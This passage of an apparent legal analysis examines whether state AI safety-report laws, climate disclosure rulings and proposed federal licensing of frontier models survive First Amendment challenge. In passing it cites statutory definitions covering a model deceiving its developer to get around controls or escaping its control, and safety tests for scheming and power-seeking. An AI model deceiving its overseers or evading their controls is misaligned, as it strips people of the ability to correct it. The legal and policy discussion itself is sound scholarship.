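If the judges affirm under *Central Hudson*, California would keep its law for now, but other disclosure rules would become harder to defend. The sugar label would be safe because the state could produce evidence about diet and health. To keep the list of regions, the state would have to show that shoppers use the information for more than curiosity. Companies would have more reason to sue over minor disclosure rules, and a state might need expert evidence to defend even a short website disclosure.

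The judges could also reverse on narrow grounds, accepting *Central Hudson* but holding that California had not produced enough evidence. Other legislatures could then hold hearings and record findings about who uses the information, which is much easier than redesigning a law. xAI brought its speech claim only on its own behalf, so an injunction on that ground would probably protect only xAI.

The most disruptive result would be a ruling that commercial speech covers only offers to make a deal and that everything else gets strict scrutiny. The list of grain regions would probably fail. The sugar label would have a better chance, because the justices in *NIFLA* left long-accepted health warnings alone. Reports on company websites would therefore be in more danger than labels on packages. Transformer reports concern that this could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, including the safety-framework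 laws in California and New York. That concern follows from xAI's theory, but *CTIA* is an obstacle to such a ruling from an ordinary panel. It would more likely come from a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges or from the Supreme Court.

The same court can block part of a disclosure law without blocking all of it. On 9 November it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations but blocked the state from requiring them to report climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

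The Supreme Court may settle some of these questions in the Oregon case, *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear it, a request they make in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). The petition asks whether intermediate scrutiny applies, and is satisfied, whenever a reporting rule aims to give buyers product-specific information that the seller already has (SCOTUSblog 2026, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). A ruling for the drug makers would remove the precedent that Bernal relied on for treating the summaries as commercial speech. It would not necessarily decide whether *Zauderer* is limited to deceptive advertising, because the justices could hold that a company's reasons for its prices are not purely factual without ruling on ingredient lists.

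## Compelled safety frameworks and risk reports

Three states require the largest AI developers to report what their models might do and how they guard against disasters. These reports mix facts with forecasts and opinions, which courts treat differently from facts. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling of 9 November 2026, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is the best guide so far to how judges will separate the two.

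### What the three laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. A California Assembly committee analyzing an earlier draft called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe as similar. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

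The main duties in all three laws fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must come about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Between them, the laws impose five main duties:

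1. *A published safety framework.* The developer must describe how it handles catastrophic risk. In California the topics include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate. The official digest on CalMatters adds the use of national and international standards.
2. *A public report with each new model.* Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that the report must appear before the developer offers the model to third parties. In Illinois, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California asks for the same summaries.
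3. *Risk assessments sent to the state.* California's large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.
4. *Incident reports to the state.* California allows 15 days, according to BillTrack50, and New York 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.
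5. *Independent audits.* Only Illinois requires these. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the annual audits begin in 2028.

Nobody appears to have challenged any of the three laws on speech grounds. Sokhansanj and Arnold's June 2026 survey describes only one suit against an AI transparency law, xAI's case over training data. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Several of the largest developers also published safety frameworks before any state required them to, so they would gain little by suing and would struggle to show that publishing one causes them irreparable harm.

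### Reports on contested content and on risks to children

The Ninth Circuit had blocked two other California reporting duties in 2024, in opinions that Judge Milan Smith wrote within three weeks of each other. One, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned social media companies' reports on hate speech and misinformation. California called that law a transparency measure and asked for lenient review. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?", according to an extract of the opinion on The Volokh Conspiracy. He considered a company's opinions about its existing policies, and its reasons for them, "different in character and kind" from the policies themselves.

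Most of a safety framework is existing policy in Smith's sense. Requiring a developer to explain why it chose one danger threshold over another would come closer to compelling the kind of opinion he protected.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a children's privacy law that more closely resembles the AI laws. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a company had to assess whether the service's design could expose them to harmful content, write a report and plan how to reduce the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold quote Smith's objection that this made companies "opine on and mitigate" that risk. He applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement on hold.

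A safety framework follows much the same steps, which is why the case worries defenders of the AI laws. But Smith objected that the state had defined the danger as speech, so companies would have to decide for it which content was bad for children. He allowed that requiring companies to measure and report other kinds of risk might raise no problem. Epidemics and power grid failures are other kinds of risk. A developer could answer that a chatbot's biological risk consists of the text it produces, so the state is again asking about speech. The state would reply that it is asking about the epidemic, and that reading the text alone harms nobody.

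### The climate disclosure ruling

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024 over two California climate laws. Senate Bill 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions annually. Senate Bill 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates that the first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675.

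Otis Wright, the trial judge in Los Angeles, refused to block either law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 while it considered the appeal, and the business groups then withdrew an emergency request to the Supreme Court, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. A panel decided the appeal a year later. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part.

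Her opinion treats SB 253 as two separate demands, based on the categories companies use to count emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines Scope 1 as emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 as emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 as all other emissions up and down its supply chain. For a carmaker, Scope 3 would include emissions from the steelworks that supply it and the cars its customers drive.

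#### Emissions from a company's own operations

Nguyen held that reports on Scopes 1 and 2 are commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations that investors can use when deciding where to invest. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her as saying that such disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets". She also noted that the law didn't require any company to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. Her reading of commercial speech covers much more than advertisements and offers to sell, which weakens xAI's narrower theory in the training-data case.

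She applied intermediate scrutiny and left open whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test could apply. She found that California had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate information and in cutting emissions. Studies supported the second interest, finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting of this kind. The challengers proposed that California cover only public companies or estimate the emissions itself, but she did not think the state had to do either.

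California lost on a third interest, preventing misleading advertising. It argued that some companies promoted a green image while lobbying against climate laws. Nguyen found no proof that companies which talked about climate change routinely misled anyone, and did not think such lobbying was inherently misleading.

#### Emissions from suppliers and customers

Nguyen reached the opposite conclusion on Scope 3 reports because they concern what other people do. Nguyen called them "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations and dealings with investors to count as commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied. At the January argument, the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how burdensome this duty is, according to Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*. A company does not hold the data, so it must collect figures from suppliers and customers or use industry averages,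 and Nguyen thought neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement. California had also offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The judge held that the state could instead encourage voluntary reports or produce its own estimates. She had rejected state estimates as an alternative for Scopes 1 and 2, where intermediate scrutiny applied, but under strict scrutiny their availability helped defeat the law. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether a court classifies the report as commercial speech.

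#### Future climate risk

SB 261 failed entirely. It required companies to predict how climate change might affect them, including through future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how their strategy should change in response. According to WilmerHale, Nguyen thought this made each company answer a "speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster adds that companies had to give these judgments within a state-prescribed framework. JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that one judge had asked how a company could discuss its strategy and oversight without evaluating climate risk and its own response.

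Here too the law failed strict scrutiny, because California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Strict scrutiny concerns only the burden on speech, so direct regulation counts as less restrictive even though most companies would rather write a report than cut their emissions. Under the same reasoning, a state should require AI developers to add safeguards before it requires them to publish their opinions about safeguards.

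#### How far the ruling reaches

The decision addressed only whether to block the laws during the lawsuit. The trial judge must still decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 duty. If it can't, the surviving reporting requirements would fall too. WilmerHale estimated that the deadline for requesting a rehearing was around 23 November and thought further review was likely.

Until a higher court changes it, *Sanchez* binds trial judges in California but not in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has readily upheld rules that require factual disclosures. In 2009, it used *Zauderer* to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has made a distinction much like Nguyen's. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), it blocked a state label for "sexually explicit" video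 games because deciding which games deserved the label was much more a matter of opinion than deciding whether a product contains a particular chemical.

### Applying the ruling to safety reports

Suppose a developer releases a new model and has to give the state or the public these five statements:

1. "In March an intruder copied some of our model's weights."
2. "The model answered 70% of the questions on a test of virology laboratory skills."
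3. "If a model scores above 60% on that test, we add a filter for biology questions before release."
4. "The chance that this model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack is low."
5. "Our safeguards are adequate."

#### Past incidents

The report of the theft is the least open to a free speech challenge, since it states a fact about the company's own operations. Other incidents take more judgment to recognise. California's definition, for example, includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could call that judgment an opinion. But any accident-reporting rule needs such categories, and an employer that must report serious injuries also has to decide which injuries are serious. The duty to report incidents is therefore not very vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

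#### Tests already run

A test score measures the developer's own product and so resembles a Scope 1 figure. The developer would reply that emissions reports help investors, while AI safety reports serve public safety, a noncommercial purpose. That reply is weaker after *Sanchez*, because the emissions reports there also served a public purpose, cutting emissions. The state needs to show that buyers or investors would also use the scores. A hospital choosing a model for its staff plausibly would, as would a fund deciding whether to back the company. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Oregon's drug-price reports, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), also helps the state because it treated "product-specific" information about goods on sale as commercial speech. That information was economic, though, so a developer could try to confine the ruling to prices.

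California's evidence here is weaker than its argument about which legal category applies. No study comparable to the emissions research shows that publishing test results makes AI safer, and the laws are too new for one to exist. The state could rely on the expert working group that Newsom convened after the SB 1047 veto, whose report drew partly on the history of the tobacco industry to argue for transparency. Each developer also chooses its own tests, so readers cannot easily compare companies' scores. A judge applying intermediate scrutiny could ask what publishing those scores achieves. The duty to report tests would probably survive, but only if the state took this question seriously.

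#### The company's existing policy

*X Corp.* supports the state's position here, because Smith accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. The rule about adding a filter is such a policy, and the developer could be held to it as to any published promise.

The developer's best objection is that the law makes a company without a framework write one, on topics the legislature picks, rather than only disclose an existing policy. A company that regards models escaping human control as science fiction must still describe how it deals with that risk. California can answer that the company may say it thinks the risk is remote and describe how it checks. The statute also leaves the thresholds to the developer, and no official has to approve the framework. It defines catastrophe by deaths and dollars, which are less open to ideological dispute than "hate speech" or "misinformation".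 The requirement would become vulnerable if the state began to punish companies for frameworks whose view of a risk it considered wrong.

#### A forecast of catastrophic risk

The statement that an attack is unlikely is the required statement most vulnerable to challenge. It resembles an SB 261 report because it is a prediction about events that have never happened, on a disputed subject. It also shares the weakness of Scope 3 data, because whether a model contributes to an attack depends on strangers who might misuse it.

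California's best reply is that a safety report forecasts what the company's own product could do to others, as a drug label does when it warns of side effects, while SB 261 required companies to report how climate change could affect their finances. The developer also already has the evidence, including test results and the model without its safeguards, whereas a carmaker has to ask its suppliers for their figures. Finally, the statute requires summaries of assessments made under the developer's own framework and does not dictate their conclusions.

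These are good answers, but I doubt they would satisfy a judge who followed *Nguyen* closely. A drug label rests on trials in which some patients had the side effect, but no such record exists for a mass-casualty attack carried out with a chatbot's help. The state could say that "we assessed the risk and found it low" is a fact about what the company did, but the same is true of any opinion a company has already formed, and *X Corp.* protected those. Under strict scrutiny, the state would easily show a compelling interest, but a challenger could argue that giving the forecast to regulators in private would be less restrictive. The duty to publish summaries of forecasts would then probably fail.

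#### A judgment that safeguards are adequate

Whether safeguards are adequate depends on how much risk a person is willing to accept, so the fifth statement is clearly a value judgment. A law that required developers to publish it would be very hard to defend in the Ninth Circuit. California's law requires the framework to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release, but the company can do this without publishing its conclusion.

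If a regulator did demand a company's verdict on its model, the state could argue that the company had already reached that verdict by releasing the model. That is true, but the government couldn't make a restaurant publish a review of a dish, even though the restaurant has presumably decided that the dish is good enough to serve.

### Reports to regulators

A developer that files its forecast privately does not have to tell the public anything. The Supreme Court suggested a similar approach in *Riley*, the case about professional fundraisers. It said North Carolina could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file with the state, which would inform donors without making the fundraisers deliver the message. Lower courts have also allowed the government to require reports it needs for its ordinary work. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a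 lawyer's claim that tax forms asking about clients who paid in cash compelled him to speak.

Keeping a report confidential does not exempt it from First Amendment review, however. The children's assessments in *NetChoice* were confidential, and California argued that this should matter. Smith held that making a company write the report was enough to compel speech, even if only officials would read it. He relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities privately disclose their major donors. The Court decided that case on freedom of association grounds, and the state had a poor record of keeping the names secret.

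Confidential filing also makes it harder for the state to defend the reports as commercial speech. Nguyen called the emissions reports commercial speech because investors could use them, and investors cannot use a report they cannot see. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny to a private filing and more lenient review to a public one. Even so, a private filing requirement would be more likely than a public one to survive strict scrutiny, because the state could argue that it had chosen the narrowest way to learn of a danger that could kill thousands of people. Challengers would then have to propose a narrower one.

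California already uses this approach for some of the most sensitive material. Incident reports and assessments of internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The forecasts published with each new model do not have this protection.

### Audits

An audit burdens the developer's speech less, because the developer mostly has to hire an auditor and open its records, and the opinions in the final report are the auditor's. Illinois also has the auditor determine whether the company has complied with the act's framework requirements, which is a fairly factual question. That is easier to defend than a rule requiring auditors to rate how dangerous a model is.

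The publication requirement is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. According to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), developers must publish redacted audit reports and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A company that must post a critical report on its own website could cite *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not require a utility to include a consumer group's newsletter with its bills. Illinois would respond that the audit is a factual inspection of the company's own conduct, not a rival's political opinions. Because the state will already have a copy, it could avoid this dispute by posting the redacted version itself.

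The companies' main worry about audits seems to have been practical. The Daily Herald reports that, after hearing from Anthropic and others, legislators amended the bill to clarify who may act as an auditor, what an audit must include and how auditors protect proprietary information. Those changes also help the law in court, because a law looks broader than its purpose requires when its duties are vague or it exposes secrets needlessly.

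### Drafting choices

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie each disclosure to the product and its users, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested subject. *Sanchez*, decided five months after they wrote, supports this advice. A drafter following the decision would ask companies to report what a model did on a named test, but not to estimate how likely it is to cause a disaster. If the legislature also wants that estimate, it could require companies to file it confidentially.

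A score of 70% on a virology test means little to most readers, so a report that gives only the score may leave out the most useful line, the company's own view of what the score implies. A law could give developers space to explain the score without requiring them to. Most would probably use it, since others might otherwise interpret the score for them.

Legislators also need to put evidence on the record. California won on emissions partly because it had studies, and lost on misleading advertising because it lacked evidence. A legislature considering an AI disclosure law could hold hearings where insurers, hospitals and security staff explain how they would use the reports. Their testimony would help to show that the reports are commercial speech. The Assembly accurately described SB 53 as a safety measure, but that description does not give a judge a link to buyers or investors.

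SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition is ordinary protection against fraud when it covers a report that customers rely on, but it would regulate political debate if it were applied to a chief executive's newspaper article on whether AI endangers humanity. Limiting it to required reports and marketing would remove most of that problem.

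Finally, a drafter can protect the rest of a law in case a court strikes down one provision. The trial judge in *Sanchez* must now decide whether California would have wanted emissions reports without Scope 3, and companies that have already filed cannot be sure the reporting requirement will last. An AI law could put incident reports, test results, forecasts and audits in separate sections, and state that each should remain in force if a court strikes down another.

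## Licences and approval before training or release

A licensing law requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing a model, whereas a law that only requires a safety report lets the developer choose when to release. Members of Congress proposed several licensing powers in late 2026. If a court treats the restricted activity as speech, those powers will be subject to the presumption against prior restraints, one of the oldest rules in First Amendment law.

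### Why courts distrust prior restraints

England required printers to get a licence until 1695, and American judges have long understood the First Amendment as rejecting that system. When the government punishes speech after publication, the public has heard the speech and can judge whether the punishment was fair, which it cannot do if a prior restraint blocks the speech. A prior restraint also gives the decision to an official who will be blamed for approving something harmful but probably not for refusing something harmless. The Supreme Court allows prior restraints only in rare cases, and the government bears a heavy burden of justifying them.

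The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's weekly paper, the *Saturday Press*, accused Minneapolis officials, in openly antisemitic terms, of protecting gangsters. A state law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge closed Near's. The Supreme Court reversed that order, five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that the officials could sue for libel but could not stop the next issue. He allowed for exceptions, such as a newspaper that published troopship sailing dates in wartime.

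Forty years later the Nixon administration argued that it had such a case when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing further extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), six of the nine justices refused. The Court's joint opinion, only a few sentences long, holds that the government had not met its burden. The test lawyers usually quote comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher credit those words to the whole Court, though only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. The majority needed at least one of their two votes, so the test still carries weight. White also stressed that Congress had never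 authorised an injunction like this one, but challengers could not use that argument against a licensing statute.

A court did stop a publication in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, had pieced together the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Judge Robert Warren thought the article would not enable a hobbyist to build a bomb but might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He granted the injunction because he thought a mistaken refusal might help bring about a nuclear war, which would be worse than seriously infringing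 the magazine's rights.

Warren's injunction against *The Progressive* lasted less than six months. In September a local newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that described the hydrogen bomb's design, which made the injunction pointless. The government dropped the case before the appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* ran the article. Warren's order binds no other judge, but it is the best precedent for a government that wants to stop people from publishing a dangerous technique, because he acted on a prediction of harm without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

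### What a licensing law for speech must contain

Courts also treat a licensing law as a prior restraint when people need the licence to speak, but they will uphold the law if it limits the licensing official's power. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a Baltimore cinema owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an owner whom the censors refused would have had to sue, persuade a judge that the film was lawful, and keep it off the screen until the judge ruled. The Court held that censors must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. The judge must then rule promptly.

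*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned the standards an official applies. The Cleveland suburb required newspapers to get the mayor's permission to put newsracks on public property, and the mayor could refuse just by declaring that a rack was not in the public interest. The Court struck down this power although the newspaper had never applied for a permit. An editor who needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften the paper's coverage in ways nobody could prove.

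Mark and Scher draw four requirements from these cases and others: clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Not every scheme needs all four. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sex shops, three justices thought the city did not have to start the lawsuit, because an applicant whose whole business depends on the licence has a strong incentive to sue. An AI company has much the same incentive. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a content-neutral permit rule for large events in parks did not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. Mark and Scher go slightly too far in concluding from this that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards. The Court still required standards specific enough to guide officials and a way to challenge their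 decisions, and it upheld Chicago's rule because the rule provided both.

Procedural safeguards also do not expand what the government may forbid. Maryland could review films before they were shown because some films are obscene, and obscenity is unprotected. Refusing a film for its politics would have been unconstitutional even if the censors had followed every required procedure.

A licence for conduct needs none of this. A drug company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is safe and effective, the agency can keep asking for more data, and the company can't sell the drug while it waits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft on similar terms. The Court noted in *Lakewood* that officials can rarely use a general requirement such as a building permit for censorship, even when the applicant is a newspaper. Courts can treat software the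 same way. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), which Judge Newman later relied on in *Corley*, the Second Circuit treated a currency-trading program as unprotected and upheld a requirement that its seller register with the government.

The distinction between speech and conduct matters more for licences than for most other AI rules. Safety regulators normally make the applicant prove its case, take as long as they need and rely on expert judgment, but the First Amendment bars officials who license speech from doing any of these things.

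### Three federal bills and an informal system

Three proposals to regulate the most advanced models were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

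Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a traditional licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, but the First Amendment would still apply because the government would be forbidding release without approval. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developers used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim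 and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, have published only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as targeted authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording is fairly close to Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case, though a danger is easier to show than certain and irreparable damage.

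Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte, who led the original version with Trahan, is not sponsoring the new one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original entered the House on 23 July and went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on that July text, described a public registry of large frontier developers. Registration is much easier to defend than a licence if officials cannot refuse it, because a developer can then register and release whatever it likes.

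A power to block a release is also less vulnerable to challenge than a duty to get approval, because the developer can go ahead if the regulator doesn't object in time. Under MONITOR, a slow regulator would stop a release by doing nothing, which is the fault the Court found in Maryland's film law.

The Trump administration already has an informal system for reviewing new frontier models. In early June the president ordered voluntary federal reviews, according to Roll Call. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the result as licensing in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write this approach into law.

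A review can be a prior restraint even if the government calls it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unlawful system of censorship. A developer that the administration had pressured to hold back a model could make the same argument if it could show an implied threat. The Commerce Department's June letter, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, might help show one. If release is speech, an unpublished framework would also fail the *Lakewood* test, because nobody can check an official's decision against standards that only the government has seen. A statute with published criteria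 would therefore be easier to defend than the present arrangement.

### Four points at which the government could require approval

The government could require approval before a training run, before a company offers a model as a service, before it publishes weights, or before researchers publish a paper. A licence is harder to defend at each successive point.

#### A large training run

A licence to run a large training job is the type of licence safest from a First Amendment challenge. The run communicates nothing to anyone outside the company, and an official can decide on the application, much like one for a building permit, from the amount of computation, the security of the site and the company's plan for stopping the run. The SAFE AI draft would regulate this stage by limiting growth in capabilities and the "inputs" to development. A limit on automated research would restrict how a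 company works but leave it free to publish what it finds. Federal rules already require many scientists to get a review board's approval before experimenting on people. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger has attacked those boards as a licensing system for speech, but the rules still stand.

A developer could reply that a training licence stops speech at its source, as a licence to own a printing press would. The Supreme Court's ruling against Minnesota's ink tax gives that argument some support. But the tax fell on a few newspapers, whereas a training licence based on computation would cover protein models as well as chatbots. The licence would become vulnerable to challenge if officials could refuse it because of what the finished model might say, or without giving a reason. The Defense Department has already punished Anthropic for criticising it in the press, so a judge could easily believe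 that officials might delay permits for a company they disliked.

#### A closed model offered as a service

If a company needed a licence to offer a closed model, the government would compare the requirement to drug approval. The company and its users would answer that the requirement blocks millions of lawful conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones. No court has settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech, so a careful drafter would write a law that could survive either ruling.

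The legal standard would depend largely on what the tests measure. As with rules on releasing weights, a test of hacking skill would probably be content-neutral, so *Thomas* would apply. A test of what the model explains about viruses would probably be content-based, and the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny and provide the safeguards.

A company can switch off a hosted model within minutes, so the government would have to explain why it can't allow the release and intervene if something goes wrong. If the model can hack, the government could argue that attackers would do much of the damage in the first few days after release.

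#### Published weights

The government has a better reason to require approval before a developer releases model weights than before it sells access to a service, because nobody can recall weights after release. But posting a file for anyone to copy also looks more like publishing than selling access does. If weights are not speech, the licence needs only a rational basis. If some releases are speech, a weights licence would closely resemble the export licence that Judge Fletcher rejected in *Bernstein* for lack of safeguards.

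A refusal may also be permanent for downloadable weights, because a developer can resubmit a hosted model with better filters, but users can strip filters from weights they have downloaded. The regulator should therefore have to reconsider a refusal when weights of similar ability become available elsewhere. After the *Press Connection* printed its letter, the government could no longer say that silencing *The Progressive* protected anyone, and a ban on one company's weights would lose its purpose in the same way.

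#### Research papers

Classifying private research is the weakest of the four. A paper on how to train models communicates ideas to other people, and an official would have to read it to decide whether to suppress it. Mark and Scher, who suggest the nuclear secrecy rules as a model, accept that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, perhaps to a lesser degree. They conclude that a ban on publication would be a "classic" prior restraint and have to satisfy the test from the Pentagon Papers case.

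They add that the restraint would arise only when the government enforced the classification, because in 1971 classification alone did not stop the newspapers from publishing. That view is too narrow, because if publishing a classified result were a crime, most researchers would stay silent as soon as officials classified it. Under *Lakewood*, researchers would not have to wait for a prosecution before suing.

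Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of AI destruction comparable to the bomb's, so the government lacked the hard evidence it would need. The government now has better evidence of what models can do, but that doesn't do much to justify blocking a paper. Someone who reads about a more efficient training method still needs chips, data, engineers and months of work before the method could harm anyone, so the damage would be neither direct nor immediate. The method would also have many harmless uses, unlike the design of a hydrogen bomb. And several laboratories often find the same method independently, so an order against one author might fail even faster than Warren's did.

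The government can also protect some research by classifying work that it funds or does itself. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication, and AI researchers who work on secret government projects could make the same promise. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order people who apply for a patent to keep a dangerous invention secret. These methods do not cover a university researcher who takes no federal money and seeks no patent.

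### Whether good procedure is enough

Mark and Scher are more confident about licences for models, which they call approval regulation. They draw on the FAA, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as examples for approving training, the release of weights and access through a service. They argue that even if models are speech, courts would probably uphold a well-designed scheme as an "administrative" prior restraint. They regard such a scheme as far from censorship, because the safety tests are for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power. They contrast this with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

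The contrast with DeepSeek is useful because a law that ignores a model's opinions avoids the worst kind of censorship. But the argument relies too heavily on procedure. Maryland's film board was also an administrative scheme, and the state's cinemas could not lawfully show a film it refused. If the First Amendment protects a model's outputs, the regulator needs both fair procedure and a strong enough reason to stop them.

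Mark and Scher partly accept this point. They think tests for biological weapons instructions might be content-based, and they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* to argue that the government can satisfy strict scrutiny without proving that an attack is imminent. But the law in *Holder* was a criminal prohibition. The plaintiffs sued before they spoke because they feared prosecution, and no official had to approve their lessons in advance. The decision therefore gives much more support to punishing a developer for releasing a dangerous model than to making every developer get permission first.

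Their advice on legislation is stronger than their First Amendment argument. They say Congress must grant the power explicitly, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required Congress to clearly authorise agency actions of great economic or political importance. They doubt that the Defense Production Act would be enough, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, sets standards but can't enforce them. All three bills would address this by creating a regulator with its own powers.

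Their other recommendations are that lawmakers should

1. assume that courts will give AI a high level of First Amendment protection;
2. base the tests on companies' own safety frameworks, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic;
3. exempt the regulator from White House review of its rules, which can take up to 90 days before public comment even begins; and
4. define when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, so that both sides know what process it is due.

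The first is prudent for the same reason as Vagle's advice to put safeguards in any licensing scheme for weights. The second would help show that the law targets recognised dangers. But companies write their frameworks to leave themselves room for judgment, and a statute that copied them would give an official the same discretion, which the Court objected to in *Lakewood*.

Mark and Scher's third recommendation, that rules should be able to change as quickly as the technology, creates a similar difficulty. A regulator that revises its tests every few months may never have standards a developer can rely on. Congress could reduce the conflict by specifying the harms in the statute, letting the regulator update the tests, and requiring it to judge each model by the tests in force when the company applied.

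### A 90-day hold on one release

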